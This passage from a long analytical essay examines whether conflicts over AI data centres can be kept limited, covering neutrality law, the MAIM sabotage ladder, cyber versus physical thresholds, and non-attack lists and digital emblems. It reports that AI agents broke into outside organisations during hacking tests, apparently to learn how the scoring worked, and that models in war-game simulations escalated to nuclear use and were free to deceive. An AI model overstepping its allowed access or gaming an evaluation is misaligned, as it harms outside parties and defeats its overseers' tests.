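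Allison cautions that nobody can establish causes without records of the decisions, so both readings remain open. The Quincy Institute's *The Coming Russian Escalation With the West* (2024) adds that Putin's red lines move with his view of the war, and that others will find out where they are only by crossing them. An observer who judged Russia's limits in 2024 by what it had tolerated in 2023 might have been badly wrong.

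A narrower limit did hold. Russia did not attack NATO territory, and NATO governments did not send their forces to fight Russia's. Allison traces this limit to a Cold War rule that the political scientist Alexander George identified, that neither superpower attacks the other's forces. The limit was simpler than the weapons rule, which depended on who had made the missile, how far it could fly and what it was aimed at. In September 2022 Russia also shared the allies' strong interest in keeping Russian and NATO forces apart, because its army was losing ground in Ukraine.

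If a state arms a partner that then strikes data centres on a rival's soil, it should expect a similar argument about who has crossed the border. The Ukrainian strikes on Yandex in 2026 show how far the old limit had eroded. To keep a border protecting its data centres, a government would have to respond to small crossings as well as large ones, and risk starting the larger war that the limit was supposed to prevent.

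### What the law allows a host state to do

A country that hosts a foreign data centre may hope to stay neutral if the owner's country goes to war. Under the traditional law of neutrality, most of which is in two Hague conventions of 1907, the warring states must leave neutral territory alone. In return, the neutral state must not let either side use its territory for military operations. The Gulf states never joined the conventions, but Kudrin (2026) notes in *The U.S.-Iran War* that many scholars think the rules bind every state.

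A state with foreign bases can hardly meet the duties of neutrality. Redaelli and Bultrini (2026), in *Gulf States and Iran*, say it would have to close the bases and detain the foreign troops. They think Gulf states that only let American forces support the war from their soil were "non-belligerents", neither neutral nor parties to the war. Italy and Germany had a similar status in 2003, when they let American forces bound for Iraq use their bases. Such a host may share legal responsibility if the war is unlawful. The victim can then demand that the host stop helping, claim compensation or suspend treaty obligations towards it, but cannot bomb it.

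Lottaz argues instead in *Gulf Limbo* that the Gulf monarchies became parties to the war by hosting bases from which the United States launched strikes. The disagreement is partly about the facts, since Redaelli and Bultrini were discussing bases that supported the war without launching attacks. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the UAE said they would not let anyone attack Iran from their territory.

The law is less clear about data centres than about air bases. The Hague rules of 1907 stop a warring state from using its own military radio stations on neutral soil, but let a neutral state leave its public telephone and telegraph lines open to both armies, as long as it treats them alike. A commercial cloud resembles a telephone exchange when it stores an army's messages, but is more like a military post when it helps the army choose targets. This matters because, according to RUSI, Ukraine's battlefield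 management system and the American targeting system Maven both run on commercial clouds. Equal treatment is also difficult when the cloud's owner is American and would not sell its services to the Chinese army.

Kudrin explains that if a host can't or won't stop a serious breach of neutrality, military manuals allow the other side to use the force needed to end it when it has no timely alternative. But the United Nations Charter restricts force on another state's territory much more tightly, and Britain's manual says that the Charter has largely superseded the law of neutrality. A government could therefore make a respectable legal case for striking a data centre in a third country, and the host could make an equally respectable case that the strike was an armed attack.

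A host country may no longer be able to choose whether it is in a conflict once missiles hit its territory. Just Security concludes that Iran started an armed conflict with the UAE and Bahrain by hitting targets there other than American bases, whether or not those countries wanted one.

### What a guarantee adds

A promise by a stronger state to defend the host country can turn a border into a threshold, because crossing it would bring another country into the war. NATO's treaty does this for the Netherlands, where ASML has its factory. The nearest precedent for a threat to that factory is Russia's claim that it could lawfully strike German factories if Germany gave Ukraine Taurus missiles. Germany held the missiles back, so the threat went untested. But Britain and France sent missiles, and Russia did not openly bomb the factories that made them.

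Even NATO's promise of collective defence leaves room for doubt, since each member decides what action it thinks necessary. After Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Pole position* (2025) argued that the West had no clear red lines even around its own territory. A single drone over a data centre would test the guarantee in the same way, and a weak response would lead the attacker to think it could send more.

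A guarantee also deters less once the guarantor is at war with the attacker. In October 2025 President Trump signed an order promising to treat an attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States. Iran still struck Qatar in 2026, when the United States was already bombing Iran and the threat of American involvement was therefore a weak deterrent.

The troops who make a guarantee believable can also draw an attack. Iran said it was hitting Gulf states because of the American forces there, and Putin has said that Western troops sent to Ukraine would be legitimate targets while the fighting lasts. A country that invites foreign troops to protect a data centre may therefore give an enemy its first good reason to attack.

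Malaysia has no comparable guarantee, but companies and customers from both the United States and China use its data centres. An attack by either country might destroy its own side's computing along with its rival's, which gives both a reason not to attack the data centres in Johor. That protection would weaken if one side moved its computing out, and the other might not notice.

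## Covert sabotage, open cyberattack and physical strikes

A government attacking a rival's data centre could secretly sabotage the computers, attack them openly over a network or bomb the building. It might try to keep the conflict small by going no further than one of these methods. Such a limit would apply to any site, regardless of its owner or location.

### The ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*

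Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arranged the methods in order of severity when they proposed MAIM, under which a state that saw a rival's project coming close to dominance would sabotage it. The prospect of sabotage would discourage both sides from seeking dominance. Their ladder is much shorter than Kahn's. It starts with spying, which tells a state what its rival is building, then moves to covert sabotage, open cyberattack, physical strikes on data centres or power plants, and finally wider hostilities against things unconnected with AI. They thought physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

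*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives two reasons for escalating in steps. The victim gets several chances to back down, and the attacker can try milder methods first, since it can't know in advance whether they will work. The escalation ladder is meant to apply pressure, but an attacker could also stop at any stage.

Three thresholds separate the four kinds of attack. Attacks become open at the first, become physical at the second, and spread beyond AI at the third. Each threshold seems to mark a difference in kind, but a victim may not be able to tell when the attacker has crossed it.

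### Sabotage or a fault

Large AI systems often break down. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or nearly eight a day. Meta attributed most of them to hardware. A company used to such frequent failures has little reason to suspect a foreign government when something stops working.

Suppose a state's analysts see a 5 per cent chance that a rival is sabotaging it this month. A serious unexplained failure happens in 20 per cent of months without sabotage and in 80 per cent of months with it. After one such failure, the analysts should raise their estimate only to about 17 per cent. If they have already caught the rival once and so start from 50 per cent, they should raise it to 80 per cent after the same failure, though it may still be an ordinary breakdown. These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't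 depend on them. Until someone discovers a campaign of sabotage, the victim will tend to mistake attacks for ordinary faults, and after that it will tend to suspect sabotage even when a failure is accidental.

Some sabotage relies on the victim mistaking it for an ordinary fault. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment plant, became public in 2010. David Sanger reported in The New York Times in 2012 that the Americans and Israelis behind it had expected the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence.

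Covert sabotage can keep a conflict small for a while, because a victim that blames a faulty part for the damage doesn't retaliate. But this doesn't yet set a limit in Schelling's sense, because the victim doesn't know that anyone is attacking, let alone that the attacker is holding back from something worse. If the victim later finds out, it has to interpret the whole campaign at once.

### Secrets that both governments keep

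In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that governments that discover an enemy's covert action often help to keep it secret. His best-known case is the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft. The Soviet Union disguised them as Chinese or North Korean and kept them away from places where the enemy might capture them. American intelligence knew about them, largely from intercepted radio traffic, but Washington said nothing in public.

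Carson gives two reasons for this. If the American public had learned that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, it might have demanded a war with the Soviet Union, which both governments wanted to avoid. Washington could also infer from Moscow's efforts to hide its pilots that Moscow wanted to keep the war limited. On this account, secrecy is a line that both governments can see although their citizens can't, and a government crosses it by going public.

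In Carson's cases, secrecy may result from restraint as much as cause it, because governments that already want a small war have more reason to hide what they are doing. Still, the Korean case meets a requirement that many proposed limits fail, since each government knew what the other was doing and had reason to think the other realised this.

Keeping such a secret would be harder in a conflict over AI. In Korea the American government held the evidence, but the victim of sabotage against an AI project would probably be a company, with customers, shareholders and outside security consultants. Since 2023 American rules have required listed companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, unless the attorney general finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. China's government has more control over what its companies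 and newspapers publish, so it could keep quiet about American sabotage more easily than Washington could about Chinese sabotage. If an incident became public in America, Beijing might wrongly conclude that Washington had chosen to reveal it.

There is a little evidence that a conflict over AI could settle at the level of covert sabotage. MIRI's critique describes two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both projects slowed but continued, and the situation was stable. MIRI counts this against MAIM because the sabotage stopped neither project, but the stability is more encouraging for someone looking for a limit that holds. MIRI admits that the sample is small, and a tabletop exercise leaves out most of the people who might leak the secret.

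A formal model supports the same conclusion. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. In this game, the United States and China would grow fastest if neither interfered, but each sabotages the other. With only one round, neither side can reward the other's restraint, so this version can explain why sabotage starts but not whether it would stay covert.

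### Intrusions that nobody ordered

Until recently, someone who discovered a skilled intrusion could assume that a person had ordered it. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

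The dates matter for attributing such an attack. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. If the victim had been a Chinese laboratory and Beijing had demanded an explanation on 17 July, Washington could honestly have denied any part in the attack, and Beijing would have had good reason to disbelieve the denial. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

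Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, had foreseen part of this problem. They asked whom a state should punish when a swarm of AI agents with no clear operator attacks it. They also expected AI to make deception easier, because it could imitate another country's coding style and habits of communication.

Accidents of this kind could damage a limit, because the victim may take an accident as proof that the rival has begun to sabotage its AI. They could also help to preserve the limit, because a government that wants to avoid a larger conflict can now accept the explanation that the agents acted by themselves, much as Washington went along with the disguise of the Soviet pilots. A government that did order an attack can give the same explanation, and the lie becomes more plausible as accidents become more common.

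### Cyberattacks and missiles

Victims can usually recognise a physical strike. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* recounts that Amazon confirmed structural damage, fires and water damage after the March drone attacks. A cyberattack that shuts down a power plant leaves no missile wreckage, so the plant's engineers will know that nobody bombed it, even if they need days to understand what happened.

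A cyberattack and a physical strike may do the same harm, since either can stop a data centre by cutting off its electricity. Governments can classify attacks by their effects or by the means used, and a threshold between cyber and physical attacks exists only if the means count. If only effects count, a cyberattack that blacks out a city for a month is on the same level as bombing its power station.

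American policy has leaned towards judging attacks by their effects. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of when the United States might use nuclear weapons, left open a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on civilian infrastructure. Wildeford and Delaney read this as covering a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They conclude that China would risk nuclear war by launching such a cyberattack on an American AI project, and that using missiles would raise the risk further.

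Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether the public thinks about effects in the same way. In the survey experiments reported in *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Americans read about attacks on the United States and were asked how the country should respond. The attacks had comparable effects, but the enemy used cyber, conventional or nuclear means. Respondents were considerably less willing to support retaliation with force after a cyberattack, even when they judged its magnitude to be similar, which suggests that they cared about the method as well as the effects.

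This is direct evidence for a threshold between cyberattacks and physical ones. As Schelling would expect, the threshold separates attacks that do the same damage. But the evidence covers only what Americans say about imaginary attacks, and a president has to consider other things, such as how the enemy will read a weak response. Schneider had earlier studied war games held at the US Naval War College from 2011 to 2016, whose players included experienced officials and officers. They too showed restraint in responding to cyberattacks, so the pattern isn't limited to people who have never thought about the subject.

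The restraint may depend on cyberattacks having done limited damage so far. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* notes that they have done real harm but have never broadly disabled an enemy's society, even in the war in Ukraine. People may tolerate cyberattacks because they don't quite believe a catastrophic one could happen. In that case the threshold could vanish after the first cyberattack that kills thousands, and AI may make such an attack more likely. Kreps and Schneider's result suggests that disbelief isn't the only reason, because people treated cyberattacks differently even when they accepted that the damage was comparable. But an experiment can't reproduce the anger that follows a real disaster.

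Some attacks also fall between the two categories. Stuxnet was software, but it physically destroyed machines. An agent who sets fire to a server hall uses no missile, and his government can deny that it sent him. A rule against "physical attack" would leave both cases open to dispute, but both sides could examine the debris to see whether a rule against missiles, bombs and drones had been broken. That rule would permit arson, which might kill people, so it would work better combined with a rule against killing.

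Neither the survey evidence nor Lin-Greenberg's work on drones shows how people would respond when the two considerations conflict. An open cyberattack on a power grid might kill hospital patients, while a missile fired at an unstaffed data centre might kill nobody. The survey evidence suggests that people would tolerate the cyberattack more, but Lin-Greenberg's players would presumably have been angrier about the deaths, if they could see them. Two governments might therefore disagree about which attack was the greater escalation.

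### Spreading beyond AI

The last threshold on the ladder concerns targets rather than methods, and it is the hardest to locate. Hendrycks and colleagues include power plants among the targets of attacks on AI. Many power plants that supply a data centre also supply homes, so an attacker could bomb one believing it was still attacking only AI, while the victim took the strike as the start of a general war on its cities.

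China might reject the distinction. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, described talk of such strikes as a threat of force against civilian infrastructure, "indistinguishable from terrorism". It listed supercomputers and chip plants alongside power grids and communications hubs as targets that a country might label a strategic threat. An editorial isn't a statement of military policy, and Beijing has reasons to describe any proposed attack in the worst terms. But if Chinese leaders see data centres as civilian infrastructure, the first missile to hit one would cross two of the ladder's thresholds at once.

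An attacker may also come under pressure to strike targets beyond AI because the earlier stages don't achieve enough. MIRI's critique distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that its plan will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm that outweighs the benefits of success. MIRI doubts that sabotage can deny anyone advanced AI. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved copy, and even Stuxnet probably damaged only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If sabotage only delays a project that might bring world dominance, a threat strong enough to stop the project would have to extend to other things the rival values.

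MIRI's argument applies most strongly to an attacker that has to stop its rival permanently. An attacker that would be satisfied with a few months' delay, perhaps while it catches up, can stay at a lower stage of escalation. The victim can't easily tell which kind of attacker it faces, so it may prepare for the worse one.

### Machines and the nuclear threshold

If hostilities between nuclear powers widened, the most important remaining limit would be the one Schelling thought clearest, which is to use no nuclear weapons at all. Governments have kept to it since 1945. They may increasingly take advice from AI systems, and Kenneth Payne of King's College London asked whether such systems would keep to it too.

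In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, act as leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal and the action didn't have to match, so a model could bluff or deceive. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, on an escalation ladder based on Kahn's.

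At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, and the models mostly stopped at the line between limited and unlimited nuclear war. Kissinger hoped in 1957 that governments could stop roughly there, but Schelling doubted it.

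Payne concluded that the taboo on nuclear weapons did not restrain his models. This fits Schelling's view that the line holds because of what people expect of each other, since a machine trained on text about the taboo need not share those expectations. Payne's finding that conflicts escalated faster when both sides' threats were highly credible is harder to reconcile with the theory of limits. In Kilgour and Zagare's model, the expectation that an enemy will respond keeps a conflict below the threshold.

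The games are weak evidence for a forecast. Payne ran only 21 of them, with models that their developers have since replaced. No human players faced the same crises, so nobody knows how often people would have used nuclear weapons in that game. Offering the models a list of nuclear options may have suggested that they were meant to use them, and nobody would die if they did. But the results show that a language model won't necessarily observe a limit merely because every government has observed it for 80 years. There is even less reason to assume that an AI adviser will respect a newer limit, such as the one between cyberattacks and missile strikes.

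### What would provoke an attack

The lines discussed so far concern how far an attacker goes. MAIM also needs a line that the rival must not cross if it wants to avoid an attack. Debate about MAIM has concentrated on this trigger, or "red line".

In one example from Hendrycks, a state would cross the limit by running thousands of AIs that do AI research without human help and so produce better AIs. MIRI objects that this limit comes too late, because a state might need very little time to turn automated programming, which its rivals would tolerate, into a weapon that could disable their nuclear forces. The rivals would have to watch more closely and react faster than MIRI thinks practical.

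Moving the trigger earlier creates other difficulties. AI's help with research grows gradually, so there is no clear day when a state goes too far, just as there is no clear line between threatening projects and consumer services. Developers also can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a model can improve a good deal after training. A foreign government has to make the same judgements from a distance, using spies' reports.

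Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will use the threat of attack to obtain inspections, which would make the trigger for an attack easier to monitor. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it could detect only through the inspections the threat is meant to obtain.

Wildeford and Delaney make a similar comparison with nuclear weapons. A missile launch is one unmistakable event, while a country can approach superintelligence gradually. Kreps, in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), worries that governments may miscalculate during a similarly long, ambiguous approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks.

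Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM has a usable trigger, since automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence under most projections, long enough for rivals to react. They put more weight on a second argument, that deterrence doesn't need a precise trigger. For example, courts enforce laws that rely on words like "reasonable". American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. States can also clarify their triggers by talking, and if talking fails, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed".

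The power grid is weak evidence, because no rival has had much to gain from blacking out the United States in peacetime. But it still seems right that uncertainty about where a limit lies may make a rival more cautious, just as a driver who doesn't know exactly where the speed camera is may slow down for the whole road.

Vagueness is much less useful in a limit than in a threat. A state that doesn't know what will provoke its rival has reason to be careful, but one that doesn't know how far its rival will go once provoked has reason to prepare for the worst, and perhaps to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is compatible with a government being vague about when it would attack but clear about the methods it would never use, which would suit someone who wants both deterrence and limits.

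Their reply is less convincing about early attacks as messages. They say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can deter a state regardless of who carries it out. But if a company's training run fails and nobody knows who was responsible, its government can't learn which rival is unhappy or what would satisfy it. Even an attack that a state openly claims is hard to interpret when the trigger is a matter of degree. The victim may have provoked it by building too large a data centre, by automating its research or by lending a model to its army, and must guess which of these to stop. The United States faced the same difficulty when Iran kept changing its reasons for attacking Amazon.

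MIRI would put the trigger much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of many chips in data centres. Spies and satellites can find a chip plant far more easily than they can detect automated research. By the tests used here, a ban on such plants would be a difference of kind, while a ceiling on the number of chips in one place would be a matter of amount, though outsiders might be able to estimate it. The world would give up a great deal, as MIRI partly admits when it says that some of the benefits of advanced AI would have to wait. A rival can recognise an order to stop where it is, but these plants and data centres already exist, so it would be ordered to dismantle what it has built, which is a demand for surrender.

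Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose instead that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks, modelled on the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. This would make the trigger matter less, because a government that expects to recover can treat an attack as a small one. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, advise states not to protect their AI projects in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation. One side could strengthen its data centres to feel safe, and the other could take this as preparation for a bid for dominance.

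### Would the United States bomb Chinese data centres?

A recent American report and the reaction to it show how easily a rival can miss the differences between methods of attack. On 27 August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published a study by Jacob Stokes, who advised Joe Biden when Biden was vice president. TechRadar's headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, attributed that advice to him. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, was a little more careful.

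The summary and recommendations of CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) do not mention strikes. Its nine recommendations include holding an exercise for American officials on when and how they might intervene to keep China from AGI, preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and setting up diplomatic channels with China on AI.

TechRadar quotes passages from the report that discuss strikes. In them, Stokes considers sabotage, whether by cyberattack or by agents on the ground, and suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He describes missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option, and says that using them would cross a major threshold. He was listing possibilities in order of risk, and his order closely follows the MAIM ladder, which has the same threshold between sabotage and bombing. TechRadar's word "bomb" therefore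 misrepresents his proposal, which "consider" describes fairly.

He takes the option seriously. At an online event a week later, he said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. His report explains why that would be difficult: the stages on the way to AGI may be hard to tell apart if it arrives gradually and outsiders cannot observe it. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called it reckless to strike data centres over how China might use them in future.

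Global Times reported that Stokes had conceded the danger of escalation, but left out that he had ranked bombing last and thought cyberattacks more tolerable. It also suggested that CNAS's ideas might enter official policy. A Chinese official who relied on this account would have learned that influential Americans were discussing strikes on data centres, but not where those Americans thought a conflict might stop.

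## Making a limit visible before a conflict

The Chinese official in that example had to learn about American limits from a newspaper's account of a think tank's report. Governments can make their limits clearer before any fighting starts by exchanging lists of sites that they promise not to attack, marking protected buildings and computers, choosing sites where an attack would be easier to interpret, and opening a channel for explaining accidents.

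### The lists that India and Pakistan exchange

Every 1 January, India and Pakistan exchange secret lists of their nuclear installations. Pakistan hands its list to an Indian diplomat in Islamabad, and India hands its own to a Pakistani diplomat in New Delhi, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026). The 2026 exchange was the 35th in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026).

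*Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024) reprints the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan, which has only three articles. The first forbids each country from taking, encouraging or joining in "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations. These include reactors, fuel and enrichment plants, and any other site with nuclear fuel or large amounts of radioactive material. The second requires each country to tell the other the latitude and longitude of its installations every year and whenever they change. The third deals with ratification.

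Each government wanted the agreement because it thought the other might attack. Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and in 1984 Pakistan reportedly received intelligence of a joint Indian and Israeli plan to bomb its enrichment plant at Kahuta. India feared the F-16 fighters Pakistan had bought from the United States.

The 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan leaves little room for argument because it has no exceptions. Additional Protocol I protects nuclear power stations but no other nuclear sites, and a station can lose that protection if it gives an army regular, significant and direct support. An enemy could claim that this exception applied. The yearly exchange of lists also shows each government that the other still recognises the limit, which a treaty alone would not do. India and Pakistan have had no bilateral dialogue since 2019, according to *Risky Business* (2025)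 by NTI, an American group that works on nuclear dangers, but they have kept exchanging the lists.

Nobody checks the lists of nuclear installations that India and Pakistan exchange. NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* reports that each side has questioned whether the other's list is complete, and that the definition of what they must declare is unclear. The agreement protects every nuclear installation, listed or not, but an air force can't deliberately spare a building that it doesn't know is nuclear.

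A government may want to leave a site off a list of protected sites, because an enemy that breaks its promise could use the list to choose targets. This risk is greatest for small or hidden sites. Frontier data centres are hard to hide. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, whose location was not then public, and two people familiar with the project later confirmed the location to Reuters. A capable enemy would learn little from a list about where such sites are, although it would learn which ones the owner most wants to keep. A government could list only the sites its rival must already know about, accepting that the others would have no protection.

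### Whether the agreement held in May 2025

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, and in May the two countries fought for four days. About 70 people died, according to Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025), and the two sides fired missiles deep into each other's territory for the first time since both acquired nuclear weapons. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) says the fighting crossed earlier thresholds in both the weapons used and their reach. But NTI found that neither side had harmed a nuclear facility.

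The one serious allegation, made in social media posts, was that India had hit Pakistani nuclear installations in the Kirana Hills, near an air base at Sargodha that India had bombed. An Indian air marshal, A. K. Bharti, denied it. TWZ's *Claims Swirl As India And Pakistan Assess Results Of Latest Conflict* (2025) quotes his reply to a journalist: "Thank you for telling us that Kirana Hills houses some nuclear installation". He added that India had not known about it.

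He may have been joking. If he meant it, either Pakistan had not listed the site or nobody had shown him the list. NTI says the lists cover civilian facilities, so a military store might not have been on them. Because the lists are secret, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, said that no Pakistani facility had released radiation, according to The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan* (2025). That makes a damaging hit unlikely, though a bomb could strike a hillside above a store without releasing any radiation. Pakistan did not accuse India of breaking the agreement by striking the hills, which is probably better evidence, because Pakistan knew what was there and had good reason to complain.

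So the limit seems to have held, but the list may not have contributed much. NTI attributes the restraint mainly to fear of fallout, which could drift back over the attacker's own territory. If neither side would have bombed a reactor anyway, four days without such an attack are weak evidence that the agreement restrained anyone. India did suspend the 1960 treaty on sharing the Indus rivers during the crisis, so it was not keeping its agreements with Pakistan out of habit.

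The war in Ukraine suggests that fear of fallout is not always enough to protect a nuclear plant. Russian forces attacked the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in 2022, although Additional Protocol I binds Russia. *Mitigating the Threat of Attacks on Nuclear Facilities* (2025), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, describes drone strikes that damaged one reactor's containment structure in April 2024 and a drone attack on an IAEA vehicle that December. Russia wanted to capture the plant rather than release its radiation, and it did not exchange yearly lists with Ukraine. One comparison can't show how much difference such an exchange would have made.

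A list of protected data centres would have to work without the fear of fallout, since a burning data centre would not spread radiation. India and Pakistan's agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities relies on a similar list, and NTI reports that India has repeatedly proposed extending it to civilian and economic targets, which are closer to data centres. Pakistan has always refused. It has weaker conventional forces than India and may not want to give up the threat of attacking India's economy. If so, a weaker state could refuse to protect a rival's data centres for the same reason.

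Akhtar and Neog doubt that India and Pakistan should widen the agreement even to large dams, as some analysts have suggested. They think the agreement has lasted because it is narrow and requires little.

### What a declared line leaves open

A government that says which targets it will spare also suggests which ones it may hit. An enemy can also push past any declared line in small steps, as Ukraine's allies may have done at the Russian border. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling illustrated these salami tactics with a child whose parents have told him not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades about, and each step is so like the one before that the parents never find the right moment to object.

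The political scientist Dan Altman has studied a quicker way of exploiting a line, the fait accompli, in which a state takes something before its opponent can react and leaves the opponent to choose between accepting the loss and starting a larger fight. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), Altman counted 112 seizures of territory between 1918 and 2016, and only 13 cases in which a public threat made a state hand territory over. Governments often look for a way to take what they want that stops just short of provoking a war.

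Data centres differ usefully from land because the victim can start rebuilding a destroyed data centre without attacking anyone, whereas it must attack to get back a seized island. The attacker has still gained time, and on the night of the attack the victim faces the same uncomfortable choice, particularly if the destroyed building was missing from the list.

An enemy can disable a protected site without hitting it. At Zaporizhzhia, shelling around the nuclear plant threatened its outside power supply and the cooling water for its reactors. An enemy that had promised to spare a data centre could bomb the substation and water pipeline that supply it, or the homes of its staff, and claim to have kept the promise. The remedy is to extend the protected boundary to everything the site needs, but it can't easily include a power plant that also serves a city. The coordinates that India and Pakistan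 exchange mark points, which suit a reactor better than a data centre campus several miles across. A list of data centres would work better if it outlined each site on a map.

An enemy could do any of this even if the victim had declared no line. A declared line at least gives the victim something specific to point to when the steps come closer, and lets it say beforehand that it will treat an attack on the substation as an attack on the site.

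### Protective emblems

Since 1864, when the first Geneva Convention adopted the red cross, armies have marked what an enemy should spare. D'Cunha and Vignati, two advisers at the ICRC, explain that the design is simple partly because people in a war had to be able to copy it quickly with whatever they had. The mark shows an enemy that the law already protects the ambulance or hospital carrying it, but does not create that protection.

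A hacker sees a hospital's network address, not the red cross on its roof, so the ICRC is developing a digital emblem, a cryptographic signature attached to the computers of medical services and Red Cross organisations. A hacker probing a hospital's system could find the signature and check that it was genuine. Soldiers can look at a red cross through binoculars without alerting the ambulance crew. The project requires that hackers can also check the digital emblem without being detected, because those who feared discovery wouldn't check.

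In July 2026 the ICRC presented a prototype digital emblem that it had built with the Swiss university ETH Zurich. Several national Red Cross societies have tested it, but the next phase of testing will take several years, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*. Two other bodies have to agree on technical standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical rules, set up a working group that planned to put its requirements through a final review by November 2025, according to IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* page. *Digital Emblems* (Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026), a version of those requirements, was still a draft in June 2026. The United Nations' telecommunications agency expects to finish its own report in January 2028, according to ITU's *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*.

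States would then have to write the emblem into the Geneva Conventions' protocols, either by amending an annex or by negotiating a new protocol, which would take longer. The project has some goodwill in China. ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026) reports that the organisers of the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen chose it as one of their outstanding cases, but the award does not commit the Chinese government to anything.

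The ICRC has faced the same objection as the list makers, that marking a hospital's servers shows an attacker where they are. Laurent Gisel, who heads its unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told Swissinfo that some people may have had the same fear about ambulances in 1864, and that "the opposite proved true". But attackers usually gain little from shooting at an ambulance and might gain a great deal from destroying a frontier data centre, so the record of marked ambulances is a poor guide to whether attackers would spare a marked data centre.

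Armies could also use the emblem to hide military systems. Gisel expects that adding the emblem to treaty law would oblige states to punish such misuse, as they must with the red cross. But the ICRC doesn't want a central body to issue the emblem, so each government would police its own army, and an enemy would have to trust that government to do so.

Philippe Stoll, who works on the project, told Swissinfo's *How do the Geneva conventions work in a cyber war?* that the emblem can't stop an attack, but that attackers "won't be able to say, 'I didn't know.'" The emblem also helps an observer recognise restraint, because a hacker who spares every marked system is probably doing it on purpose. But a real accident would weaken the limit more, since victims are slower to excuse a hit when mistakes are rare.

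Software can read a digital mark, so the emblem may suit attacks that software carries out. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July could in principle have had orders to leave any marked system alone, though such agents might not obey.

No such emblem is in development for AI facilities. The IETF group is not defining emblems that lack a physical counterpart, according to the IETF's *Reply to LS on initiation of two new work items*, and no physical sign exists for a data centre. The nearest sign is three orange circles in a row, which marks dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, whose destruction would release something deadly. States would first have to agree that data centres deserve special protection.

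The digital emblem could still help with the shared cloud regions that are hardest to classify. A hospital's systems could carry it even if an army rented machines in the same building. A hacker could then attack the army's systems and leave the hospital's alone. A missile can't separate the two, but the emblem would give an officer planning a strike one more way to learn that a hospital depended on the building.

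### Building far from cities

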